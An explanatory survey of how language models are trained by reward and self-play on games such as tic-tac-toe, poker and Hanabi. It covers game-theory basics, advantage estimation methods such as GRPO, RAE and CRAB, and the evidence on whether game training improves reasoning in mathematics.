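# Training language models for strategic choice in multi-agent games: methods, tests and risks

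## Games, equilibria, theory of mind and how language models are trained by reward

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token, then draws one according to those probabilities. Developers first fit the weights to a huge body of text and then train the model further for particular uses. They can do this by having the model play games with other players and rewarding it according to the results. The other players may be copies of the model, other models or simple programs that follow fixed rules, and the games range from calling heads or tails to poker and bargaining. Developers more often train models on mathematics and coding problems, which differ from games because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend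 on what another player does, as the success of a bid or a bluff does.

Interest in training language models for strategic choice is partly practical. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out that developers are building infrastructure that lets software agents from different organisations deal with each other, but that the usual training treats all other agents as part of a fixed environment.

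Training through games is much older than language models. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM improved a checkers program by having it play against itself, and in the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used the same method to bring a backgammon program close to the level of the best human players. Researchers call this method self-play, because the learner's opponents are current or earlier copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined self-play with records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero learned without those records. None of these programs used language. Cicero, Meta's 2022 player of the board game Diplomacy, joined a language model to a separate planning system. By 2025, researchers were training the language model itself as the player. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train a model with four billion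 weights on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi.

### What makes a choice strategic

A choice is strategic when the best action depends on what others will do and they are reasoning about the chooser in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* marks the boundary of the subject with the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one traveller in ten on the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. If nothing else matters, he only has to estimate the dangers and take the safe bridge. The problem changes if an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at any one bridge. She would expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks, but she can follow that reasoning as well as he can, and so on without end. His choice is now strategic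 because the pursuer, unlike the rocks and cobras, adjusts to his plans.

Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, describes a game by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Chess is a game of perfect information because both players see everything that has happened. Poker has hidden information because each player holds cards the others cannot see, and so does the river crossing, because the fugitive cannot tell which bridge the pursuer has picked. A strategy specifies an action for every situation the player might meet. Machine-learning researchers usually speak of a policy, the rule a player uses to choose an action based on what it has seen. For a language model, the policy is the model with its current weights.

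*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a best response as the strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given the opponent's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise over their actions.

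### Matching pennies

The proviso about randomness matters even in the smallest games. In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, Even wins 1 from Odd; if they differ, Odd wins 1 from Even. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain equals the other's loss. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the losing player would gain by switching.

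In matching pennies, Odd wins 1 point when the two coins differ and loses 1 when they match. If Even plays heads with probability $p$, tails earns Odd $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, and heads earns $1 - 2p$. For example, if Even plays heads 70% of the time, Odd can earn 0.4 a round by playing tails. Odd has no profitable choice only when $p = 0.5$, where heads and tails both earn zero on average. The same argument applies to Odd's probabilities, so in the only equilibrium both players choose heads and tails with equal probability and earn zero on average.

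*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the exploitability of a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game as what the opponent earns with a best response minus what the opponent would earn at equilibrium. For Even's 70% habit, this is 0.4 minus 0, or 0.4. In such games, a strategy belongs to an equilibrium exactly when its exploitability is zero, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) explains. Papers differ in how they calculate exploitability for a pair of strategies. The 2026 paper takes the larger of the two players' exploitabilities, which gives 0.4 if Odd is playing the equilibrium. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) takes the average, which gives 0.2 for the same pair. Readers therefore need to check the definition before comparing figures from different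 papers.

An equilibrium strategy protects its user but doesn't exploit an opponent's mistakes. If Even plays heads 70% of the time and Odd randomises equally, Odd earns zero on average, the same as against a perfect opponent. Odd can earn an average of 0.4 a round by always playing tails, but an Even who notices can switch to tails and win 1 a round. Much of the disagreement over what a strategic model should learn is about this trade-off between safety and profit.

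Measuring exploitability exactly is feasible only in small games, because the calculation has to cover every position that could arise. *Approximate exploitability* puts two-player no-limit poker at about $10^{160}$ decision points. The usual substitute is to train an opponent to beat the strategy and measure how much it wins. Any winnings prove that the strategy is at least that exploitable, but a failure to win proves much less, because a better-trained opponent might still find a weakness.

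### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game in which two players could both do better by working together, which Even and Odd cannot. Two people arrested for the same robbery sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. In one of Liu and colleagues' test games, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

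Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does. A player needs to know only its own payoffs to see this. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does are called social dilemmas.

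Repetition changes the calculation if nobody knows which round is the last. With a known last round, the argument for defecting survives: both players defect at the end, so nothing they do in the round before can affect it, so they defect there too, and the reasoning runs back to the start. (People seldom play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that, outside the final few rounds, they behave much as they do when the length is uncertain.)

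Suppose instead that after every round the game continues with probability $\delta$, and that the other player uses tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the opponent's previous move. Three ways of playing against it are worth comparing:

- Always cooperating earns 3 a round, or $3/(1-\delta)$ in expectation.
- Always defecting earns 5 once and 1 from then on, or $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$.
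- Alternating, starting with a defection, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or $5/(1-\delta^2)$.

At $\delta = 0.9$, a player facing tit-for-tat earns a total of 30 by always cooperating, 14 by always defecting and about 26.3 by alternating between the two, so a purely selfish player does best by cooperating. Cooperation beats permanent defection when $\delta$ exceeds one half, and alternation when $\delta$ exceeds two thirds. If the chance of another round is below two thirds, tit-for-tat cannot keep a selfish opponent cooperating.

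The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in the early 1980s. He invited game theorists to submit programs to a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit-for-tat won. It won again in a second tournament, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. But in the closest replication among a set of anniversary tournaments in 2004 and 2005, it finished fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. How well a strategy scores depends heavily on who else is playing. Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally make a wrong move, each mistake sets off a long run of alternating retaliation. Over a long game, their average score falls to that of two players who choose each move by flipping a coin, which with these payoffs is 2.25 a round instead of 3. Repetition makes reciprocity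 possible, but reciprocity is not the only stable outcome, because permanent defection remains a best response to itself however long the game lasts.

### Theory of mind and its orders

Tit-for-tat responds only to the opponent's last move, but the fugitive at the river tries to work out what his pursuer is thinking. This requires theory of mind, the ability to infer another agent's beliefs, intentions and goals. The term comes from psychology. Among the founding works, *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) cites David Premack and Guy Woodruff's 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 study of how young children understand false beliefs. In Wimmer and Perner's best-known story, a boy puts chocolate in one cupboard and leaves, his mother moves it to another, and the child being tested has to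 say where the boy will look. A child who names the new cupboard has given the chocolate's actual location instead of where the boy believes it is. *ZenGen* (2026), which sorts social reasoning into 71 kinds of task, similarly defines belief attribution as working out what an agent believes and where the belief came from, while keeping "A believes X" separate from "X is true".

Players can hold beliefs about each other's beliefs, and a belief's order is its number of layers. In matching pennies, if Odd works out that Even expects Odd to play tails, Odd is attributing a first-order belief to Even. If Odd works out that Even thinks Odd expects Even to play heads, Odd is attributing a second-order belief to Even, meaning a belief about a belief.

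Economists use a related hierarchy for actions, the level-*k* model, which Liu and colleagues apply to language models. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. If level 0 is instead Even's habit of playing heads 70% of the time, Odd plays tails at level 1, Even plays tails at level 2 to match, Odd plays heads at level 3, and Even plays heads again at level 4. Reasoning more deeply helps a player only when it puts them one level above their opponent.

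A player can predict an opponent's action without inferring its beliefs, though the two methods often lead to the same move. In matching pennies, Even wins if the two coins match and Odd wins if they differ. If Even has mostly played heads, an Odd who only counts past moves will predict heads and play tails. But if Odd sees someone falsely tell Even that Odd is about to play tails, Even will play tails to match. An Odd who relies on the count still plays tails and loses, while an Odd who infers Even's new belief plays heads and wins. Both are doing opponent modelling, which means estimating how another player will act, or what it believes and wants, and using the estimate to choose a move. Only the second tracks beliefs, which means keeping a running estimate of what the other player believes as the game goes on. A test can distinguish the two only if it includes cases where the opponent's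 habits and its information would lead it to different moves.

Inferring a belief is also a different problem from using one. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) argues that formal accounts of mind-reading generally take the other person's state of knowledge as an input, without working it out. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, what the characters in a situation believed, then asked it to choose an action that depended on those beliefs. Its choices followed no clear pattern across tasks, and it did no better with first-order than with second-order beliefs. Although this is only one small model, long since overtaken, the result shows that a model can have the right belief in its prompt and still choose the wrong action.

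A high score is also weak evidence of good reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe a symmetric game whose equilibrium and payoffs imply that two players who both choose A lose 8 each, and two who both choose B earn 1 each. If one chooses A and the other B, the A player earns 5 and the B player earns 0. Suppose one player chooses by flipping a coin, and the other correctly predicts the 50-50 odds and gives the best response, B. The player who reasoned well earns 0.5 on average, while the coin-flipper averages 3.

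### Learning from reward

The simplest way to teach a model to play a game is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate examples of good play and counts every example equally. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, needs no examples. The model produces a rollout, which is one sampled response or one complete play of a game, and a program assigns the rollout a number, the reward. In a game, the natural reward is the payoff.

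The training algorithm then has to turn that number into a change in the weights. Policy-gradient methods do it by making the actions in good rollouts more probable and those in bad rollouts less so. In symbols, the direction of the change is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the expected reward, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $s_t$ for what the model has seen by step $t$, and $a_t$ for the token or move it chose. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ is the change in weights that would make that choice more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to go, and in which direction.

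An advantage is the difference between how well an action turned out and a baseline expectation. Without the baseline, a game whose rewards all lie between 10 and 12 would reinforce every action the model tried, and the useful difference between 10 and 12 would show up only slowly, through the noise. A common older method, PPO, learns its baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a work on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. GRPO samples several rollouts from the same starting point and compares each with the group:

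$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, but four are enough to show the mechanism. If a model plays four single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and each combination of choices occurs once, the mean reward is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 1.92. The standard deviation uses $G$ as the divisor, following the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026).

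| Model's choice | Other player's choice | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | +2.75 | +1.43 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | +0.75 | +0.39 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −1.25 | −0.65 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −2.25 | −1.17 |

Mutual cooperation earned more than the average reward, so GRPO reinforces it slightly. But the advantages of the two defections sum to +0.78 and those of the two acts of cooperation sum to −0.78, so the update as a whole makes defection more likely. The model can learn to defect this way without understanding why defection is dominant.

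If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) finds this problem most evident on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. In a game, it arises when the model always beats its opponent or never does. GRPO also limits the size of each update. It stops rewarding a change once the probability of a token has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the rollout was sampled, and it adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

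In its simplest form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which is a problem in longer games because it penalizes a sound opening for a blunder ten moves later. Yuan and colleagues instead score each turn by the rewards that follow it. They also compute a separate baseline for each role, since the first player in tic-tac-toe should expect better results than the second. Piche and colleagues start a group of complete games from the same random seed, so that all have the same deal, and compare each game's return with the average of the others.

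### When the other players are learning too

The payoff of a move in a game depends on the other players' policies. If those players are also training, the payoff changes while the model learns, whereas a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns the same reward throughout training. Researchers call an environment that changes in this way non-stationary. Piche and colleagues note that ordinary policy-gradient methods assume a stationary environment, which is reasonable for a single learner but false when several learn at once.

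In matching pennies, two players who learn by policy gradient can circle the equilibrium indefinitely without settling on it. If Even starts at 70% heads and Odd at 50%, tails earns Odd an average of 0.4 a round, so Odd shifts towards tails. Once Odd favours tails, heads has a negative expected payoff for Even, who also shifts towards tails. When Even's share of heads drops below one half, heads becomes the better choice for Odd, who starts to shift back, and the cycle continues. Each update is correct against the opponent that produced the data, but it is soon out of date because that opponent keeps learning.

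Training against a fixed opponent, one whose policy does not change, removes the problem but can leave the learner exploitable. If Even is frozen at 70% heads, training pushes Odd towards playing tails every time. That is the best response to this opponent and earns the full 0.4 a round, but it has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game. Nobody could detect this weakness from Odd's training record.

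## Self-play: training a model against copies of itself

In self-play, the learner plays against itself instead of a fixed opponent, so its opponent improves whenever it does. This doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, as Even and Odd's circling in matching pennies shows. In most of the work on language models described here, researchers are less interested in equilibrium than in whether practice at games makes a model reason better elsewhere. Games are attractive for this because they can supply new positions without limit, while good training problems in mathematics and science are expensive to collect.

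*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three zero-sum text games: tic-tac-toe, the three-card betting game Kuhn poker, and Simple Negotiation. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources that each values differently, and the player whose holdings grow more in value wins. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. "Base" means that it had been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant.

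### One training step of SPIRAL

Each training step begins with a batch of complete games. The current model plays both sides (some other methods pick opponents from saved earlier copies), and a prompt tells it which player it is. On each turn, the model receives the position as text, then writes its reasoning and a move. The training program extracts the move, updates the position and passes the turn to the other player. The only reward comes at the end of the game, when the game engine gives 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, or 0 to both for a draw.

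The program then computes an advantage for each seat. Liu and colleagues call their method role-conditioned advantage estimation, or RAE. It keeps a separate running average of results for each role in each game and subtracts that average from the latest result:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Here $G$ is the game, $p$ is the role, $R_p$ is the result for that role and $b_{G,p}$ is its baseline. With $\alpha = 0.95$, each update moves the baseline 5% of the way towards the new result.

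Suppose the first mover wins 80% of the time and there are no draws. The first mover's average result is 0.6 and the second mover's is −0.6. Once the baselines have settled at those values, the advantages are:

| Result | First mover's advantage | Second mover's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First mover wins (80% of games) | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Second mover wins (20% of games) | −1 − 0.6 = −1.6 | 1 + 0.6 = +1.6 |

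An upset therefore counts four times as much as an expected win. (SPIRAL updates the baseline just before subtracting it, which makes the advantages 5% smaller.) Without the baselines, every advantage would be 1 or −1, and a win from the favoured seat would count as much as a win from the other. The baselines reduce the mean squared advantage, a rough measure of the noise in training, from 1 to 0.64. A single baseline shared by both roles would have no effect here, because the two results always sum to zero, so their average is zero.

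The update then changes the probability of everything the model wrote in that role during the game, including its reasoning, in proportion to the advantage. Liu and colleagues ran 400 steps with 128 samples each, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 graphics processors.

### Thinking collapse

When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning, which they call "thinking collapse". Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to a bare move such as "bet". They report that the loss of reasoning occurred within 100 steps in one passage and after 200 in another. Mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With the baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and scores on general reasoning rose from 40% to 47%.

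Liu and colleagues attribute this state to noisy updates, though they don't show how noise leads to short answers. The reward depends only on the moves, so it does little to preserve the reasoning. Since both seats use the same weights, a model that stops reasoning faces an opponent that has also stopped, so it can still win half its games.

### Fixed opponents

To test whether it matters that the opponent changes during training, Liu and colleagues also trained the model against three fixed opponents: a player that moved at random, Mistral-Small-3, and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. Against the two language models, performance improved at first and then levelled off, and reasoning improved less than it did with self-play.

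The learner's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model was exploiting a static opponent. In self-play, it won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own copy from 16 steps earlier, which they take as a sign that the challenge kept pace with the learner. Win rates alone can't establish either interpretation, and the difference in reasoning scores is better evidence. A model that was becoming a better player would also beat Gemini more often, and a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its earlier self.

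Yuan and colleagues made a more direct comparison in MARSHAL, because they tested the resulting models on other games. They trained one model on tic-tac-toe by self-play and another against a fixed expert program. The table gives average scores, with a slash between the scores for moving first and moving second. Connect Four is similar to tic-tac-toe but larger, Leduc Hold'em is a larger poker game than Kuhn poker, and Simple Hanabi is cooperative.

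| Training on tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 75.3 / 32.1 | 30.7 / 14.9 | 58.4 / 27.7 | 29.8 |
| Fixed expert | 88.0 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 5.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 | 12.2 |

Training against the fixed expert worked better than self-play for tic-tac-toe, although the test opponents were also expert programs, so familiarity may account for part of that lead. Self-play did better in Connect Four and Hanabi, and the result in Leduc was mixed. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert kept most of its skill at that game but scored exactly zero in all five others. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a collapse of strategy, although zeros across such different games could also mean that the model had stopped producing legal moves.

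### MARSHAL: credit for each turn and each role

SPIRAL gives every turn in a game the same advantage. Yuan and colleagues instead add up the rewards from each turn onward, then subtract the average of those sums for the same role:

$$R_k = \sum_{j \ge k} r_j, \qquad A_k = R_k - \text{mean}(R^{p})$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward on turn $j$, and $R^{p}$ is the collection of all such sums for role $p$ in the batch. This method adds up the rewards before standardising them, whereas the existing version of GRPO for step-by-step rewards standardises each reward before adding them up.

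Suppose a model wins one game in three turns and another in five, and the only reward is 1 for each win. The average reward over the eight turns is 0.25. Centring before summing gives the opening move of the short game an advantage of $1 - 3 \times 0.25 = 0.25$ and the opening move of the long game $1 - 5 \times 0.25 = -0.25$, even though both led to a win. Summing first gives every turn a return of 1, so the average return is also 1 and every advantage is zero, as it should be when both results are equally good.

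The method is still coarse because it uses one average for the whole game. If a player earns a point on each of four turns, the returns are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the last two turns get negative advantages even though the player scored on them too. This adds noise to training but doesn't bias it.

The second change, separate averages for each role, is similar to what SPIRAL does. Without it, the Leduc Hold'em score of the model trained on Kuhn poker fell from 63.9 to 35.7 when moving first, and from 62.1 to 21.5 when moving second. Removing it made less difference to a model trained on Hanabi, where both players earn similar returns. Removing the turn-by-turn scoring raised the poker model's first-mover score in Kuhn poker, its training game, from 79.0 to 92.5, but hurt its performance in Leduc, which is a larger game.

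MARSHAL also differs from SPIRAL in its mix of games. Its models compete in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker but cooperate in Mini Hanabi, where both players earn a point for every card that either plays correctly, so each has to work out what the other's hints mean. Training started from Qwen3-4B, which already reasoned before answering. The generalist model, trained on all three games, improved on Qwen3-4B by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% in Simple Hanabi, neither of which it had trained on.

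The tic-tac-toe specialist never trained on a cooperative game, yet it scored 50.5 in Mini Hanabi and 29.8 in Simple Hanabi, within about five points of the Hanabi specialist's 55.6 and 33.9. This makes the Hanabi result hard to credit to practice at cooperation. The models probably improved partly by learning to make valid moves. MARSHAL's reward subtracts 10 for an invalid move, while the most a player can earn from a game itself is 4.

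### GameSmith: writing new games and checking them

Models soon stop learning from self-play on a few simple games. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's three games with four models and found that the share of games ending in a draw rose from 7–13% to 25–31% over 200 steps. Competent players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and when every available move leads to a draw, there is nothing to learn.

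Li and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5 write new games. Acting as designer, it described the rules in ordinary language, and then, acting as engineer, it turned them into code within one of three templates: placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards, or trading resources. The template's code deals the cards, hides private information and assigns the rewards. GPT-5 filled in the rules specific to each game, such as which moves are legal, how a hand scores and who has won. In one game, a player who completes a square in a single colour loses. In another, the best hand is the one whose cards add up closest to a target without going over.

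Code can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. Most of GameSmith's checks start two versions of a game from the same random seed, make the same moves in both and compare what happens. For example, changing the symbols on the board must not change the result, and swapping the opponent's hidden cards must not change the player's view until the cards are shown. A different model, Qwen3-32B, then writes its own implementation from the designer's rules without seeing GPT-5's code. If the two implementations ever give different results, Li and colleagues reject the game. They also reject duplicates.

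The final set included 26 of the 80 proposed games. With variations in rules, size and notation, these games and SPIRAL's three made 336 versions in total.

To test the checks, Li and colleagues planted 30 faults in SPIRAL's games, and the checks caught them all. Only the second implementation caught the faults that swapped winner and loser, because a game with that fault still ends normally and gives rewards that sum to zero. Two models can misread the same rule in the same way, so Li and colleagues also inspected ten accepted games by hand. Eight matched their rules exactly. Of the other two, one rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases, and one added an ending that its rules didn't specify.

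### CRAB: a baseline for rarely visited games

Hundreds of versions create a problem for RAE, because a training run visits most of them only a few times. With SPIRAL's settings, a baseline that starts at zero has moved only 23% of the way to the true average after five games. Li and colleagues' replacement, CRAB (corpus-regularised advantage baseline), borrows information from the other games:

$$b_i = \frac{K'\,\bar{y} + \kappa\, m}{K' + \kappa}$$

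Here $\bar{y}$ is the average result of the other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch, and $K'$ is the number of those plays. $m$ is the result predicted from the game's rules, its size and the seat by a linear model fitted to all earlier batches. The constant $\kappa$ sets how much weight this prediction gets. The prediction counts for most when $K'$ is small, but $\bar{y}$ outweighs it as $K'$ grows.

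Li and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 4 and play each sampled version five times, so the baseline normally gives equal weight to the prediction and to $\bar{y}$, the average result of the other four plays. If those four plays were three wins and a loss, $\bar{y}$ is 0.5. With a prediction of 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, and a win in the fifth play gets an advantage of 0.7. CRAB then subtracts half of a rough estimate of how good the position was before each move, so that winning from a poor position counts for more.

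Li and colleagues froze a model partway through training and measured how far each baseline was from the true expected result. The mean squared error was 0.240 for the batch average alone, 0.129 for the prediction alone and 0.096 for the combination. The difference also showed in training on the new games with Qwen3-4B-Base. With RAE, reasoning scores fell below their starting point by step 40 and recovered only near the end. With CRAB, scores stayed above the starting point at every checkpoint tested. Across four models, CRAB finished ahead by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

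### What carried over outside games

Liu and colleagues tested SPIRAL on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games won by Qwen3-32B, a model eight times the size of Qwen3-4B-Base. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | Imitating the larger model's games | Self-play |
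|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on every model, but the gain varied widely. It was over 10 points for the two Qwen base models and 1.4 for the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained extensively on reasoning. Training on a variety of games made little difference to Qwen3-4B-Base, which reached 43.4 with Kuhn poker alone.

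To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which is unsurprising because few mathematics problems require it. These habits became more common as mathematics scores rose, which is consistent with transfer but doesn't prove that the habits caused the improvement.

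GameSmith's models first imitated games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, which Li and colleagues call distillation, and then trained by self-play. A control group instead imitated Qwen3-32B's answers to logic, spatial and mathematics problems, using an equal amount of text. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Distilled: non-game problems | Distilled: SPIRAL's games | Distilled: GameSmith's games | GameSmith plus self-play |
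|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Training on the new games gave better results than training on the old ones for all four models, and better results than training on non-game problems for three. The exception was Mistral-Nemo, which learned far more from the non-game problems and got slightly worse after training on SPIRAL's games.

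Yuan and colleagues tested whether the training transferred to a setting closer to the games, in which several copies of a model work on a question together. Their generalist raised the average over seven benchmarks from 72.5 to 76.0 in a debate system and from 79.1 to 82.2 in a cooperative system. The largest gain, 10 points on a mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30. The researchers argue that competitive games help most in debate and cooperative games in collaboration. But in the cooperative system, the poker specialist and the Hanabi specialist both averaged 81.5.

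### How much of the gain comes from strategy

In GameSmith, most of the gain came from imitating a teacher model, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 19.4 points in total, 15.3 of them from imitating the teacher on ordinary problems. Using the new games instead added 1.7 points, and self-play added another 2.4. The self-play figure may be slightly inflated, because Li and colleagues used a selected checkpoint for self-play, at step 120 of 200, but the final weights for the distilled models.

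The strongest evidence that GameSmith's games have a distinct benefit comes from mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 on the mathematics benchmarks after training on them, compared with 40.6 after training on the non-game problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the teacher's play in the new games contained more arithmetic, because many of the games score hands or inventories with sums and bonuses. Training on SPIRAL's games, which need less calculation, gave a score of only 39.6. If that explanation is right, the benefit came more from practising arithmetic than from outwitting an opponent.

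SPIRAL's self-play models beat the imitators without a teacher, so a teacher can't explain their result. Learning to follow instructions and answer in the expected form might explain more of it. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. In Pig Dice, which wasn't in the training set, the base model won 0.2% of games, and training on any one of SPIRAL's three games raised that to about 98%. The ordinary instruction-tuned version won 97.6% without this training. Across six games, the instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% and SPIRAL's model 59.5%, so self-play on three games brought the base model roughly to where ordinary assistant training would have put it.

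Reasoning scores for a base model also depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and extract the answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues report 73.4% for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, while Li and colleagues report 63.2%. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, report 56.4%. Their best training raises it to 74.0%, about the same as Liu and colleagues' score for the untrained model. The three scores for the untrained model span 17 points, which is more than a 10-point gain over a base model.

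Li and colleagues tested the effect of format by keeping the teacher's moves but deleting its reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base's score then fell from 45.5 to 28.8, because the model began almost every response with an answer and skipped the reasoning. Copying the form of an answer is therefore harmful by itself. The test doesn't cover the more useful habit of reasoning first, then answering in the expected form, which both game and non-game data would teach.

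Another possibility is that self-play mostly brings out abilities the model already has. In their overview of *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues describe the method as "automatically selecting generalizable Chain-of-Thought patterns from pretrained LLMs", meaning patterns of written reasoning that the model learned before it played any games. The gains across models fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with the lowest average and had the most room to improve, yet it gained only 2 points, while Octothinker, a Llama-derived model with extra training to prepare it for reinforcement learning, gained 8. GameSmith's results also fit, since only about 1,000 of the teacher's games produced nearly all the benefit of distillation. However, the collapse against a random opponent shows that some game rewards bring out nothing useful.

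Other groups have had mixed results with SPIRAL. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The score on Minerva Math, a set of technical problems, rose from 24.3% to 42.3%, close to the original result. But the score on AMC-23, a school mathematics competition, fell from 50% to 45%, where Liu and colleagues had found a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The fall is only two answers on a 40-question test, and Feng and colleagues' setup used about 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 for the original, so this is weak evidence against the original result. When Yuan and colleagues applied SPIRAL to Qwen3-4B, the average over seven benchmarks rose by 3 points, but two of the seven accounted for all of the gain. Li and colleagues used self-play on SPIRAL's games after distillation, and it added between 0.2 and 1.9 points.

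Feng and colleagues also object to the reward. Rewarding a win reinforces whatever the model wrote before it, whether that was an expected-value calculation that would work anywhere or a rule of thumb such as "King beats Queen". They therefore have GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game. Training then gives more weight to games with abstract reasoning and adds a bonus when the reasoning develops from turn to turn. This raised scores on AMC-23 to 60% and MATH-500 to 76%, 5 points above their SPIRAL run. Because the method brings a stronger model back into training, this time as a judge, the improvement is weak evidence of what a model can learn from winning and losing alone.

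Molfetta and colleagues varied the quality of the play used for training. They used self-play on four board games to train networks of the kind used for chess and Go, then trained language models on records of the networks' search. As a control, they replaced the search records with moves from a simple rule-based bot. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1 to 36.6 with the search records and to 33.9 with the bot's moves, a gain of 12.5 points compared with 9.8. The difference was larger in unfamiliar games, where the win rate rose from 15% to 45% with the search records and to 35% with the bot's moves.

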